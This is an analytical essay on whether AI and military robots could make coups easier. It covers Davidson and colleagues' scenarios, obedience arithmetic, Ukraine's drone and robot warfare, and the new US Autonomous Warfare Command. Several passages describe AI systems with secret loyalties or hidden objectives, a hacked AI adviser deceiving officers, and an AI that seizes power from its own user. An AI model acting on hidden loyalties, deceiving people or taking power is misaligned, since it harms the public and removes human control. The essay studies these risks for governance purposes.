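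The flawed command structure scenario comes closest to what happened in Seoul. The plotter already has the right to give orders, so he does not need to hide anything in the machines or break into them, but he may not know how they will react. The report considers an army more likely to deploy machines that have never encountered a coup in training than machines trained to take part in one. Such machines might or might not treat an order to surround parliament like any other order. A president who guessed wrong would have revealed his plan and gained nothing, although the report suggests that a powerful AI adviser could help him predict the outcome.

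Secret loyalties raise the question of why arms manufacturers do not stage coups with the weapons they make. Davidson told AXRP that manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and those soldiers are committed to the rule of law. He added that armed forces buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI company could remove the need to conspire. An army with many contractors might still depend on that company if they all used its AI to design their products. The company's AI would then be a single point of failure, because an error in it or its capture would turn a decisive share of the force.

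A hacker could disable some of an army's machines and use others, so he would not have to take over all of them. In one scenario described by Davidson and colleagues, a president does this after the legislature opposes him. They concede that attacking many systems at once sounds implausible, but argue that hurried developers might reuse the same software across most of an army's machines, so that a few weaknesses would expose the majority. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of a civilian organisation, the AI company Hugging Face, though this does not show that they could break into weapons.

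In a country that has not automated its army, someone trying to seize power would have to build up a force quickly and in secret. Raising a private army today takes years and involves so many people that the state would notice. In the report's scenario, an AI company has replaced its workers with robots and built a large industrial base by the time the government tries to break up the company. The chief executive then has the robots manufacture thousands of small armed drones.

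This scenario depends on extremely fast technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defends a similar assumption, arguing that AI could produce a century of progress in less than ten years because the total research effort of AI systems is growing much faster than that of human researchers. But it also predicts slower gains in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, which would hinder the secret build-up. AI might design a drone in a day, but testing it, obtaining the materials and powering a factory all take time and leave evidence. The route seems least implausible for a company that already has large factories and a legitimate reason to run them.

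AI could also assist a coup in which people do all the fighting. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already won. The hacked adviser would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's theory. It might be more effective, because an officer who knew that his colleagues used the same adviser would also know that they had received the same message.

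### Ten commanders

Automation might help a president carry out an illegal order by reducing the number of people who can refuse it. Suppose he needs ten unit commanders to obey, and each does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If machines that always obey replace seven of the units, only three commanders can still refuse, and the chance that all three obey is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The president is then almost five times as likely to get full obedience, even though the remaining commanders are no more loyal than before.

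Singh found that real commanders do not decide independently. Suppose the president is equally likely to look strong or weak on the night of the coup attempt. Each commander obeys with probability 0.95 if the president looks strong and 0.65 if he looks weak. Each still obeys 80 per cent of the time, but the commanders now tend to obey or refuse together. In the extreme case, they all follow the same signal and make the same choice.

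| How the commanders decide | Chance that all obey: ten commanders | Chance that all obey: three commanders and seven obedient machine units |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Partly on whether the president looks strong | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All on the same signal | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The president gains less by replacing some of the commanders when they tend to act as a group. If they all follow the same signal, he gains nothing, because the three who remain are as likely to refuse as the original ten were.

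The machines could also change what the remaining commanders expect. An officer who knows that seven of the ten units will certainly obey has good reason to think the president will win. If that raised each remaining commander's probability of obeying from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance that all three obeyed would be about 0.86. The first calculation could therefore overstate or understate the effect of automation.

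It also assumes that the machines never refuse or fail. Machines that run the same software might well all refuse or fail at once, because of a fault, a successful attack by the president's opponents or a rule that their designers built in. Let *m* be the probability that all seven machine units work and obey. When the commanders decide independently, the president's chance is 0.51 × *m*, which is better than the original 0.11 if *m* is above about 0.21. When they decide partly on whether he looks strong, *m* has to be above about 0.54 for his chance to improve. A president whose commanders decide independently could therefore gain even from quite unreliable machines.

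The example requires all ten commanders to obey, which is a strict condition. If any seven were enough, and ten human commanders decided independently, the probability that at least seven would obey is 0.88, so automation would add little. The example fits an operation that one person can halt, as Colonel Kim briefly did in Seoul. It is less useful for coups like those in Dahomey and Ghana, where most soldiers only had to do nothing.

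### Self-coups and coups from below

The same arithmetic would work against officers plotting to overthrow a president. Suppose a colonel needs all ten units to stand aside while he seizes the palace, and each does so independently with probability 0.8. His chance of success is again 0.11. If seven of the units are machines that will defend the president, he cannot bluff them over the radio or win them over by exploiting grievances, so his chance falls to zero unless he can disable them or take over their controls.

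Automation could therefore make self-coups easier and coups from below harder, as long as the machines obey the president. But a chief of staff who controlled the machines could use them against the president. If designers made the machines do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the seven units would not resist the colonel either, and his chance of success would rise to 0.51. Davidson told AXRP that a loyal tenth of an automated force could likewise prevail if the rest did nothing.

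A president might try to avoid these dangers by keeping the controls to himself, but a plotter who captured him, or the system that transmits his orders, might then gain control of the whole force. Coups from below would still be possible, but plotters would target a few people and computers around the president instead of trying to win over the battalions.

The two effects might not balance out. Powell and Thyne's figures suggest that officers have attempted far more coups than sitting leaders, although their count was not meant to include every self-coup. If armies gave presidents control of their machines, the total number of coups could fall. But stable democracies, where officers hardly ever attempt coups, would gain little and would lose soldiers' reluctance as a check on their elected leaders.

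A president with obedient machines might rarely have to use them. Davidson expects him to show as little force as possible, because it helps him if people still see his rule as legitimate. He would ignore one limit on his power after another, and opponents would give up as they realised he could clear the streets whenever he wanted.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the argument speculative. No army has robots that can replace its soldiers in every role, and no past coup shows what such robots would do. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power in this way. Davidson also told AXRP that he expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields, but they can't easily check whether a plan for outmanoeuvring a legislature is right.

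The authors reply that governments and companies need to prepare before the capabilities arrive, because AI progress is fast and good rules take time to write. That is a sound reason to study the problem early, but it does not show that the danger is large. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as less important only than a takeover by AI itself, partly because many people want power and a ruler with loyal machines might keep it for a very long time. This is a judgement that nobody has the data to test. The routes also differ in how speculative they are. A flawed command structure requires capable autonomous weapons and a bad decision about whom they obey, while a secret build-up requires AI to transform industry first.

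Competition between AI developers might also keep would-be rulers in check. If several companies had equally good systems, a legislature or a rival could use one to uncover a plot that relied on another. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead. They note that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific reasoning. They also cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the four months after AI fully automates AI research. A company that fully automated its research four months before its competitors could therefore end up far ahead of them.

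Some of the evidence that Davidson and colleagues cite suggests that AI capability is becoming less concentrated. Only four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching the best models with relatively little computing power. Davidson and colleagues consider these trends weaker than the pressures towards concentration, but they present no test that would settle the question. Competition would probably be most useful against hackers and secret build-ups, since both depend on a lead in capability. It would do little about a flawed command structure, because a rival company's AI cannot easily override robots that already obey the president.

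Armed forces also inspect what they buy, and they have good reason to look for hidden loyalties in a weapon. *AI-Enabled Coups* answers that the inspectors might have weaker AI than the supplier, or might arrive too late because someone had compromised the supplier's systems years before. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. Inspection can therefore work, but an army would need access that suppliers may be reluctant to give.

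Inspectors may also miss a robot that is loyal to a single person, because an army tests whether a weapon carries out its commander's orders, and such a robot would pass that test easily. To catch the problem, they would have to test what the robot does when the commander's order is illegal. "AI-Enabled Coups" therefore also recommends rules about who gives the orders, for example that no single person should direct enough military AI for a coup.

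A plotter might also lose control of his own machines, since an AI able to take over a country for him might keep it for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept this but doubt that it makes anyone safer. A president who knew his machines were unreliable would be foolish to use them. But if they only seemed loyal, he might go ahead, overthrow the government and then lose power to the AI.

This creates a problem for safety research, because the more reliably engineers can make AI follow its user's intentions, the less a plotter has to fear from it. Davidson accepted on AXRP that making AI reliable in this way would increase the risk of a coup if everyone would otherwise have known that AI was untrustworthy. He did not think it would make much difference if people were going to trust the AI anyway.

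Finally, a coup leader has to govern. The Ghanaian soldiers who handed back power had enough guns, but they could not run the country without the people who opposed them. Davidson and colleagues respond that AI workers could replace civil servants and strikers, and eventually even the ruler's own supporters. That would require far more automation than the coup itself, because a few hundred machines might take a capital but could not staff its hospitals, ports and power stations. As long as armies are easier to automate than whole economies, a leader could seize power with machines and still depend on millions of people to keep it, including those who maintain the machines.

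## Ukraine: how many people a robot force still needs

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of how many people it takes to run a force of machines. Drones cause most of the casualties, and Ukraine's ground robots now make about 7,000 trips a week to and from the front. Almost all of these machines still need someone to steer them and others to arm and repair them and keep their radios working.

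### What the figures measure

Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently put out of action in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70 per cent, to drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine has an obvious interest in high numbers, and so do its combat units, which earn points for each hit and exchange them for more drones and other equipment. Units must submit a video of each hit, which Brave1, a state-backed defence technology body, checks. Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* cites an estimate by Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides. Latvia supports Ukraine and may have used Ukrainian data, but the bureau, unlike the combat units,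 does not receive equipment for reporting high figures.

These percentages show which weapons hit people, not how many soldiers the weapons replaced. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that pilots of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch, flew 710,564 missions between September and November 2026. Their commander said that they had killed or wounded 50,289 Russians and that 82 of their own soldiers had died. If he is even roughly right, drones have done much more to protect the soldiers who use them than to replace those soldiers.

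Figures for ground robots, small vehicles on wheels or tracks, are less complete. Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the defence ministry had ordered more than 22,000 for the year but would say only that "thousands" had reached combat units. The only exact delivery figure it gave was 2,069, for robots that units had chosen themselves through a state marketplace. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) puts the orders at 25,000 and reports a target of 50,000 robots built by the end of the year. Orders can be slow to reach the front, and 24tv.ua's *Эволюция войны* (2026) reports that a tax dispute held up thousands of machines that spring.

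The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October, four times the 7,511 in January. The monthly figures in LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) add up to about 171,000 missions in ten months. Units also earn points for these missions, but only if they succeed. OKdiario's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026) points out that when the ministry published its June total, it did not say how many robots it had lost or how many missions had failed.

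Official numbers also conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports one Ukrainian tally of more than 4,000 Russian ground robots hit in 2026 alone, while the General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 is 3,213. The tallies may be based on different definitions of a hit, but the gap is a good reason to treat all such totals as approximate.

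The share of supply and evacuation runs that robots make would be more useful than the number of missions, but the available shares come from individual units. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that robots make up to 90 per cent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment and all evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Both units specialise in robots, so the average across the army is probably much lower. Ukraine's defence minister wants robots to take over all front-line supply. Russia's defence ministry has promised that its evacuation units will be fully supplied with robots by the end of 2026 (TASS, *Russian troops to be fully supplied with robots for evacuating wounded*, 2026).

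Combat accounts for only 2 per cent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Most of the rest are transport, which can save lives even when many robots are lost. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out. The drivers and stretcher-bearers whom these robots replace never had much say over whom the army attacked, so replacing them does little to make a coup easier.

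### Assaults without infantry

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only flying and ground drones. The brigade's commander had given his units a week to organise it. They rehearsed three times, and the attack took an hour or two, according to officers interviewed for the Kyiv Independent's *The Counteroffensive* (2025). Some drones exploded at the Russian positions and others fired machine guns. Infantry then secured the ground. Participants say in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* that the Russians destroyed none of the drones, but that one robot got stuck and another bogged down on its way back.

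Almost everything known about the attack comes from the brigade. When the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) reported the attack, the brigade's spokesperson had not given its date or exact positions.

The 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots in the Kharkiv region. Drones and exploding ground robots had struck the soldiers' fortifications, and the survivors gave up as another robot approached, according to Hubina's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). The two survivors wrote their offer to surrender on a piece of cardboard, and aerial drones guided them to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Ukrainian infantry entered the position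 only after that, Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports.

The assault came seven months after Lyptsi, and the brigade called it the first confirmed successful assault by unmanned machines alone. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed another first, saying that robots and drones had captured a position whose defenders surrendered. Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that officials did not disclose the location and that nobody could verify the claim independently. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that Zelenskyy made the claim in a speech for defence industry workers that also promoted Ukraine as a partner on weapons.

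Reports of such attacks became more common during 2026. In May, National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified position with drones and ground robots, News Anyway reports. That month the 100th Brigade attacked with three robots, one of them a decoy, according to 24tv.ua's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In July the 33rd Assault Regiment sent robots with heavy machine guns against Russian troops, who reported over the radio that they were under fire but did not realise robots were shooting at them. All the robots then returned to base, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*.

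The largest reported attack may have failed. Russian military channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots had advanced near Lyman in late October 2026 and that Russian drones had stopped them. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), and it was unclear whether infantry had also taken part. The Russian channels had an incentive to publicise wrecked Ukrainian robots, but their claim at least suggests that a large group of slow vehicles is vulnerable to an enemy with drones.

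### Who was steering

At Lyptsi every drone had its own pilot. The pilots worked from several locations and followed the attack on a shared video feed. Most ground robots still have their own operator, who steers by camera from a shelter, so the armed ones are remotely operated weapons.

Other weapons need a pilot for only part of an attack. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing their radio link, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. If a person has already chosen the target, the drone is only completing an attack that person started.

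Russia's V2U attack drone can identify targets without an operator. If it also attacks them on its own, it is an autonomous weapon. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has fielded such weapons but gives no figure for how often they attack without a pilot.

A ground robot reported as "autonomous" may drive itself without choosing whom to attack. 24tv.ua describes large drones dropping robots behind Russian lines, and the robots advancing autonomously from there. According to the 3rd Army Corps' own account of its September operations, summarised by Defence24, operators used the robots to fire on Russian positions and then blew the robots up inside the fortifications.

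Radio problems are the main reason for adding autonomy. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told an official interviewer that communication was the most important and most difficult part of using ground robots. OKdiario reports that hills, trees, buildings and even trenches can cut the signal, and that a robot that loses it may stop or go out of control. Developers are therefore working on signal relays, back-up channels and more autonomous modes. An army that lets a drone finish its attack without a signal does so to overcome enemy jamming, not to guard against disobedient pilots, but the pilot still loses the power to stop the attack.

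### The people behind 100 machines

Fewer than 100 soldiers took part in the Lyptsi operation, including pilots, planners, and supply and support staff, and they launched about 30 drones. That is at most about 3.3 people per drone.

Five to seven people began planning the attack, and the team grew once rehearsals started. They updated their route maps almost daily because a single rainstorm could change the ground. Photographs from the brigade show technicians soldering components and working on the software of radio modules. A ground robot's operator sees the terrain from a low camera, so a reconnaissance drone, usually with its own pilot, has to watch from above. Besides the pilot, the crew of a small attack drone often includes a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives.

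Each robot also comes with a control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, according to the defence ministry in Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026). To support their crews, fighting units have their own workshops, technical centres and teams of analysts, the chief of the General Staff said in UNN's *Drones, robots, and AI are changing the 'kill zone' on the battlefield*.

The Lyptsi figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would be needed to keep 100 machines running around the clock. If about 30 of the soldiers were pilots, there were up to 70 others, or 2.3 per machine. The table assumes three eight-hour shifts a day.

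| Arrangement for 100 machines | Operators | Other staff, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, everyone works once | 100 | 233 | 333 |
| Around the clock, only operators work in shifts | 300 | 233 | 533 |
| Around the clock, everyone works in shifts | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Around the clock, one operator per ten machines, only operators work in shifts | 30 | 233 | 263 |
| Around the clock, one operator per ten machines, everyone works in shifts | 30 | 700 | 730 |

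With one operator per machine, around-the-clock operation would therefore take roughly 500 to 1,000 people. Lyptsi was an experiment, and a practised unit might need fewer planners. The ratio of people to machines would also be lower if some of the surveillance drones that watched the attack were not counted among the 30. Supply robots that moved for only eight hours a day would need one shift of operators instead of three. But the estimate leaves out factory workers, guards, replacements for soldiers who are ill or on leave, and the infantry who secured the position.

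A coup plotter might need the machines for only one night, so the total of 333 is the most relevant. That is more than twice the force behind the Gabon coup and about 70 per cent of the number of special forces soldiers General Kwak sent to the National Assembly in Seoul. Robots that needed this many people would hardly reduce the number who had to cooperate. They would also make secrecy harder, because nobody could map routes, set up relays and rehearse three times without telling the crews something.

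Unlike the soldiers in Seoul, a drone pilot in a distant shelter would not face an angry crowd or risk a fight with loyal troops, although he could still go to prison if the coup failed. He would also find it harder to stall unnoticed, because a commander watching a shared video feed would see his drone hanging back. But he could blame a lost signal, which happens often enough to be believable.

### Whether autonomy removes the operator

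*Ghost in the Machine*, a March 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Western armies are wrong to expect machines to replace large numbers of soldiers. Historically, it says, when two equally advanced states fight for survival, each responds to the other's escalation, and in the end only large numbers of people can settle the war. Governments have repeatedly hoped that a new weapon would let them avoid raising such large forces. In the 1950s, for example, the United States relied on nuclear weapons, but these did not help it win smaller wars. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst wrongly predicted that the American military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025.

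The article also argues that removing soldiers from the battlefield shifts the danger to other people. An enemy that cannot reach drone pilots may instead target the engineers, factory workers and technicians who keep the drones flying. Opponents of a coup could not persuade the plotter's drones to stand down, but they might still appeal to the workers who charge and arm them.

In work for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google Cloud and Airbus, argues the opposite. According to Vision of Humanity's summary, he says that ageing countries need machines that can fight because they are running out of recruits, and that military power will depend on combining AI with robots and building them in large numbers. Vision of Humanity also describes a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At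 that ratio, 100 machines would need one operator at a time.

That would eliminate most of the pilots but not the other staff. In the estimate based on Lyptsi, going from one operator per machine to one per ten removes 270 operators and leaves 233 to 700 other people. Even with no operators, a force of 100 machines would need those people until robots could do the repairs, loading and planning. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight.

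Progress has nevertheless been faster than some supporters of military robots expected. In 2018 the military analyst Mick Ryan predicted that armies would use tens of thousands of ground robots by the middle of the century. Ukraine ordered about that many in the first half of 2026. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes the present machines as a first generation that works in teams with soldiers and conventional weapons.

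*Ghost in the Machine* is more convincing about long wars than about coups. A state fighting for survival faces an enemy that will keep replacing its losses, but a coup plotter may need only enough machines to hold a few places for a night. The number of people he needs depends less on the fighting than on how many support staff the machines require and what he wants the machines to do once they arrive.

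### From a trench to a parliament

Robots in Ukraine have mostly destroyed positions, carried loads and made it deadly to move. A coup also requires people who can hold buildings, detain officials, control crowds and get the public to obey the next day.

| Task in a coup | Closest demonstrated use in Ukraine | What the demonstration leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people away from a place | Drones make movement near the front extremely dangerous | Doing so without killing civilians |
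| Holding a building | Robots have driven defenders out of fortified positions | Infantry secured the ground at Lyptsi and in July 2025 |
| Detaining people | Drones have escorted soldiers who surrendered | Capturing someone who runs, hides or resists |
| Controlling a crowd | None in these operations | Moving unarmed people without a massacre |
| Being obeyed the next day | None in these operations | Getting officials and workers to carry out orders |

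Drones are best at keeping people away. A Ukrainian military spokesperson told the Kyiv Independent that drones can find and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults there. This matters for a coup because a plotter who can keep lawmakers out of a parliament, as Yoon tried to, may not have to occupy the building. But drones at the front keep people away by killing them. A president using remotely operated drones in his capital would need pilots willing to kill lawmakers, or a threat convincing enough that nobody tested it.

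The surrender in July 2025 is the closest thing to an arrest, but the two Russians had survived explosions, expected another and wanted to give themselves up. Robots have also carried prisoners away from the front. A special operations unit called Artan reported doing this in the summer of 2026, according to London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). A minister who locks his office door does not want to surrender, and the plotter may need him alive to sign an order or appear on television. Most assault robots carry guns, grenade launchers or explosives, which can kill him but cannot physically seize him.

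Buildings would also hinder a robot force, because they block radio signals and their stairs, doors and barricades would obstruct vehicles built for fields and tracks. AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford University research cited by Vision of Humanity. A capital would be easier in other respects, since its roads are paved and the plotter might face no enemy drones until loyal army units arrived with drones and jammers.

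Controlling crowds may be the hardest task for machines made for war. At the front, anyone moving in the open is probably a soldier, and killing him serves the army's purpose. In a crowd outside a parliament, almost everyone is a civilian, and a massacre could turn undecided officers against the plotter. Soldiers and police can push people back, argue with them or wait, while a drone with an explosive charge can only threaten them or explode. Police forces could buy less deadly machines, but Ukraine's battlefield successes are not evidence that those would work against crowds.

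Controlling a population has historically taken far more people than defeating its army's forward positions. *Ghost in the Machine* notes that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000 troops, while the Soviet Union used four times as many to suppress the 1968 uprising in Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country. A ruler whose police and officials kept working would need far fewer troops than an invader.

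## The US Autonomous Warfare Command: pace and control of automation

Ukraine built its robot force while fighting off an invasion. The United States has more money and time, and can still decide who will control its machines before it owns many of them. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), which would put the armed forces' drone and robot programmes under one officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use.

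### From Replicator to AutoWarCom

In August 2023 the US defence department launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous machines cheap enough to lose in a war with China. The Intercept (2024) describes them as self-piloting ships, large robot aircraft and swarms of small attack drones. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, wanted them to be "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

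DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets for delivering them, and that the Wall Street Journal revealed a string of test failures in September 2025. Late that year Pentagon leaders moved the work to Special Operations Command under a new name, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integrating it.

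In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for up to $54.6 billion for this small office for fiscal 2027, which would make it one of the department's largest programmes. The office received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, so the increase would be more than 24,000 per cent, based on figures DefenseScoop (2026) took from the department's research budget document. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes it as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

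Part of the jump comes from regrouping, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates all unmanned efforts for the first time, including training and maintenance. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion the department requested a year earlier for autonomy across all its branches, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

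| What the comparison covers | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $225.9 million received | Up to $54.6 billion | About 240 times |
| All autonomy in 2026, "drone dominance" in 2027 | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion | 4 times |
| All autonomy in 2026, both drone categories in 2027 | $13.4 billion requested | $74.2 billion | 5.5 times |

The categories do not match exactly, because the 2027 totals include defences against enemy drones. Even so, a four- to sixfold rise is a better estimate of the change than the figure for DAWG alone. Congress also has to provide the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that, for the second year running, the administration assumed in its defence request that lawmakers would provide some of the funds in a separate budget bill.

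The offices in charge changed almost as quickly as the budget. Hegseth first announced a sub-unified command, a smaller headquarters under an existing command, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In mid-2026 he put DAWG, the counter-drone task force and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, under a single manager for unmanned systems. That manager reported to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth announced the plan for a four-star command three months later.

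### The planned headquarters

The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip American forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. Each of the eleven combatant commands is responsible for a region or a type of task, and the newest, Space Command, dates from 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

AutoWarCom would also do some of the military services' work. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities". His memo, quoted in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026), gives it its own manpower, budget and acquisition authorities and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel. Congress gave Special Operations Command similar powers in the 1980s. Each service would also set up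 a component command for autonomous warfare, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They also run the unmanned systems office that had answered to the deputy secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. There now appears to be one fewer official between the programme and Hegseth, though this affects planning and purchases, not orders to attack.

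On 30 November 2026 West and Strasiser set deadlines. They wanted to send guidance to the armed forces and instructions on robotics careers to the services by 4 December, and to consult Congress on the new authorities by 31 December. The Pentagon is to send President Donald Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to start work in a limited form, known as initial operational capability, by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

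Title 10 of the US Code lets a president establish a combatant command and notify Congress afterwards, so creating the headquarters alone might not require a new act. Vincent, however, reports that a new unified combatant command requires authorisation in statute. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and only legislation could transfer purchasing and personnel powers that the law reserves for the services. Hegseth could delegate to AutoWarCom only powers he already holds.

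### What speeds automation up and what slows it down

The United States started Replicator to compete with China. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems and adapt them faster, the United States will enter future wars with advantages that quickly erode. It also notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy gives China less priority than the 2022 strategy did. The request for drone funding still grew, so competition with China cannot fully explain the increase.

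Cost is the reason Pentagon officials now stress most. The war in Ukraine persuaded many of them that a cheap drone can destroy very expensive equipment, and that even the United States cannot afford a force made up only of costly ships and aircraft. West and Strasiser included "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission statement. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the most senior American officer, expects autonomous weapons to be a "key and essential part" of future operations, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

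A shortage of recruits, which Urbanski emphasised as a reason for ageing countries to automate, is a weaker explanation for military automation in the United States. The US Army missed its recruiting target by about 15,000 soldiers in 2022 but met its targets in 2024 and 2025.

Fear of casualties is probably a stronger motive. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says the appeal of taking people out of the loop is "extremely high". *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (Defense Priorities, 2026) adds that wars with few casualties may be riskier, presumably because leaders would find them easier to start. A leader would similarly find a self-coup easier to attempt if he no longer had to ask soldiers to risk their lives or freedom for him.

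Jamming disables remotely operated drones, but it also pushes armies towards autonomy, as it has in Ukraine. A ThreatBeat essay predicts that autonomous systems will form units as large as battalions and coordinate without human intervention, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". If commanders believed this, they would remove operators even when they had plenty.

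Testing has been an obstacle, as the failures in Replicator suggest, and Hegseth has tried to shorten it for counter-drone weapons. On 28 September 2026 he ordered departments to finish legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and told the services not to repeat one another's safety reviews unless there is a new risk. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order covers only counter-drone weapons and does not change the rules for using them. If he extended the same approach to attack drones, an official with doubts would find it harder to delay a decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing and oversight instead of removing them, partly because soldiers will not use weapons they do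 not trust.

Production problems also slow automation. The Cipher Brief reports that early efforts ran into unreliable hardware and supply-chain trouble. In December 2025, the United States banned many Chinese-made drones and parts. Olaf Hichwa, a co-founder of the American drone maker Neros, said the Pentagon sometimes buys what looks good in a demonstration, such as a swarm that impresses visiting generals.

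Doctrine, the agreed way a force fights, may take longest to develop. The retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan called the budget request a potential $55 billion mistake because the armed forces have not worked out how to use what they are buying, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Several of these obstacles would also hinder a coup plotter. He could ignore doctrine for a night, but he could not use drones that had failed their tests or had not yet been delivered.

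### Who could order the machines to act

Under Title 10, orders for operations run from the president to the defence secretary, then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president and may pass on presidential orders, but does not command forces. Hegseth's memo says AutoWarCom will support the geographic commands. It would therefore supply machines and trained crews, but an order to use its drones in the Middle East would normally go through Central Command, and an order to use them inside the United States through Northern Command.

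Under that plan, creating AutoWarCom would not remove anyone from the chain that leads to an attack. It might add someone, since the general who wanted the drones would need the cooperation of the general who had them. But the law allows the president to change the chain, and neither Hegseth's announcement nor the November memo rules out AutoWarCom directing some operations itself, as Special Operations Command sometimes does.

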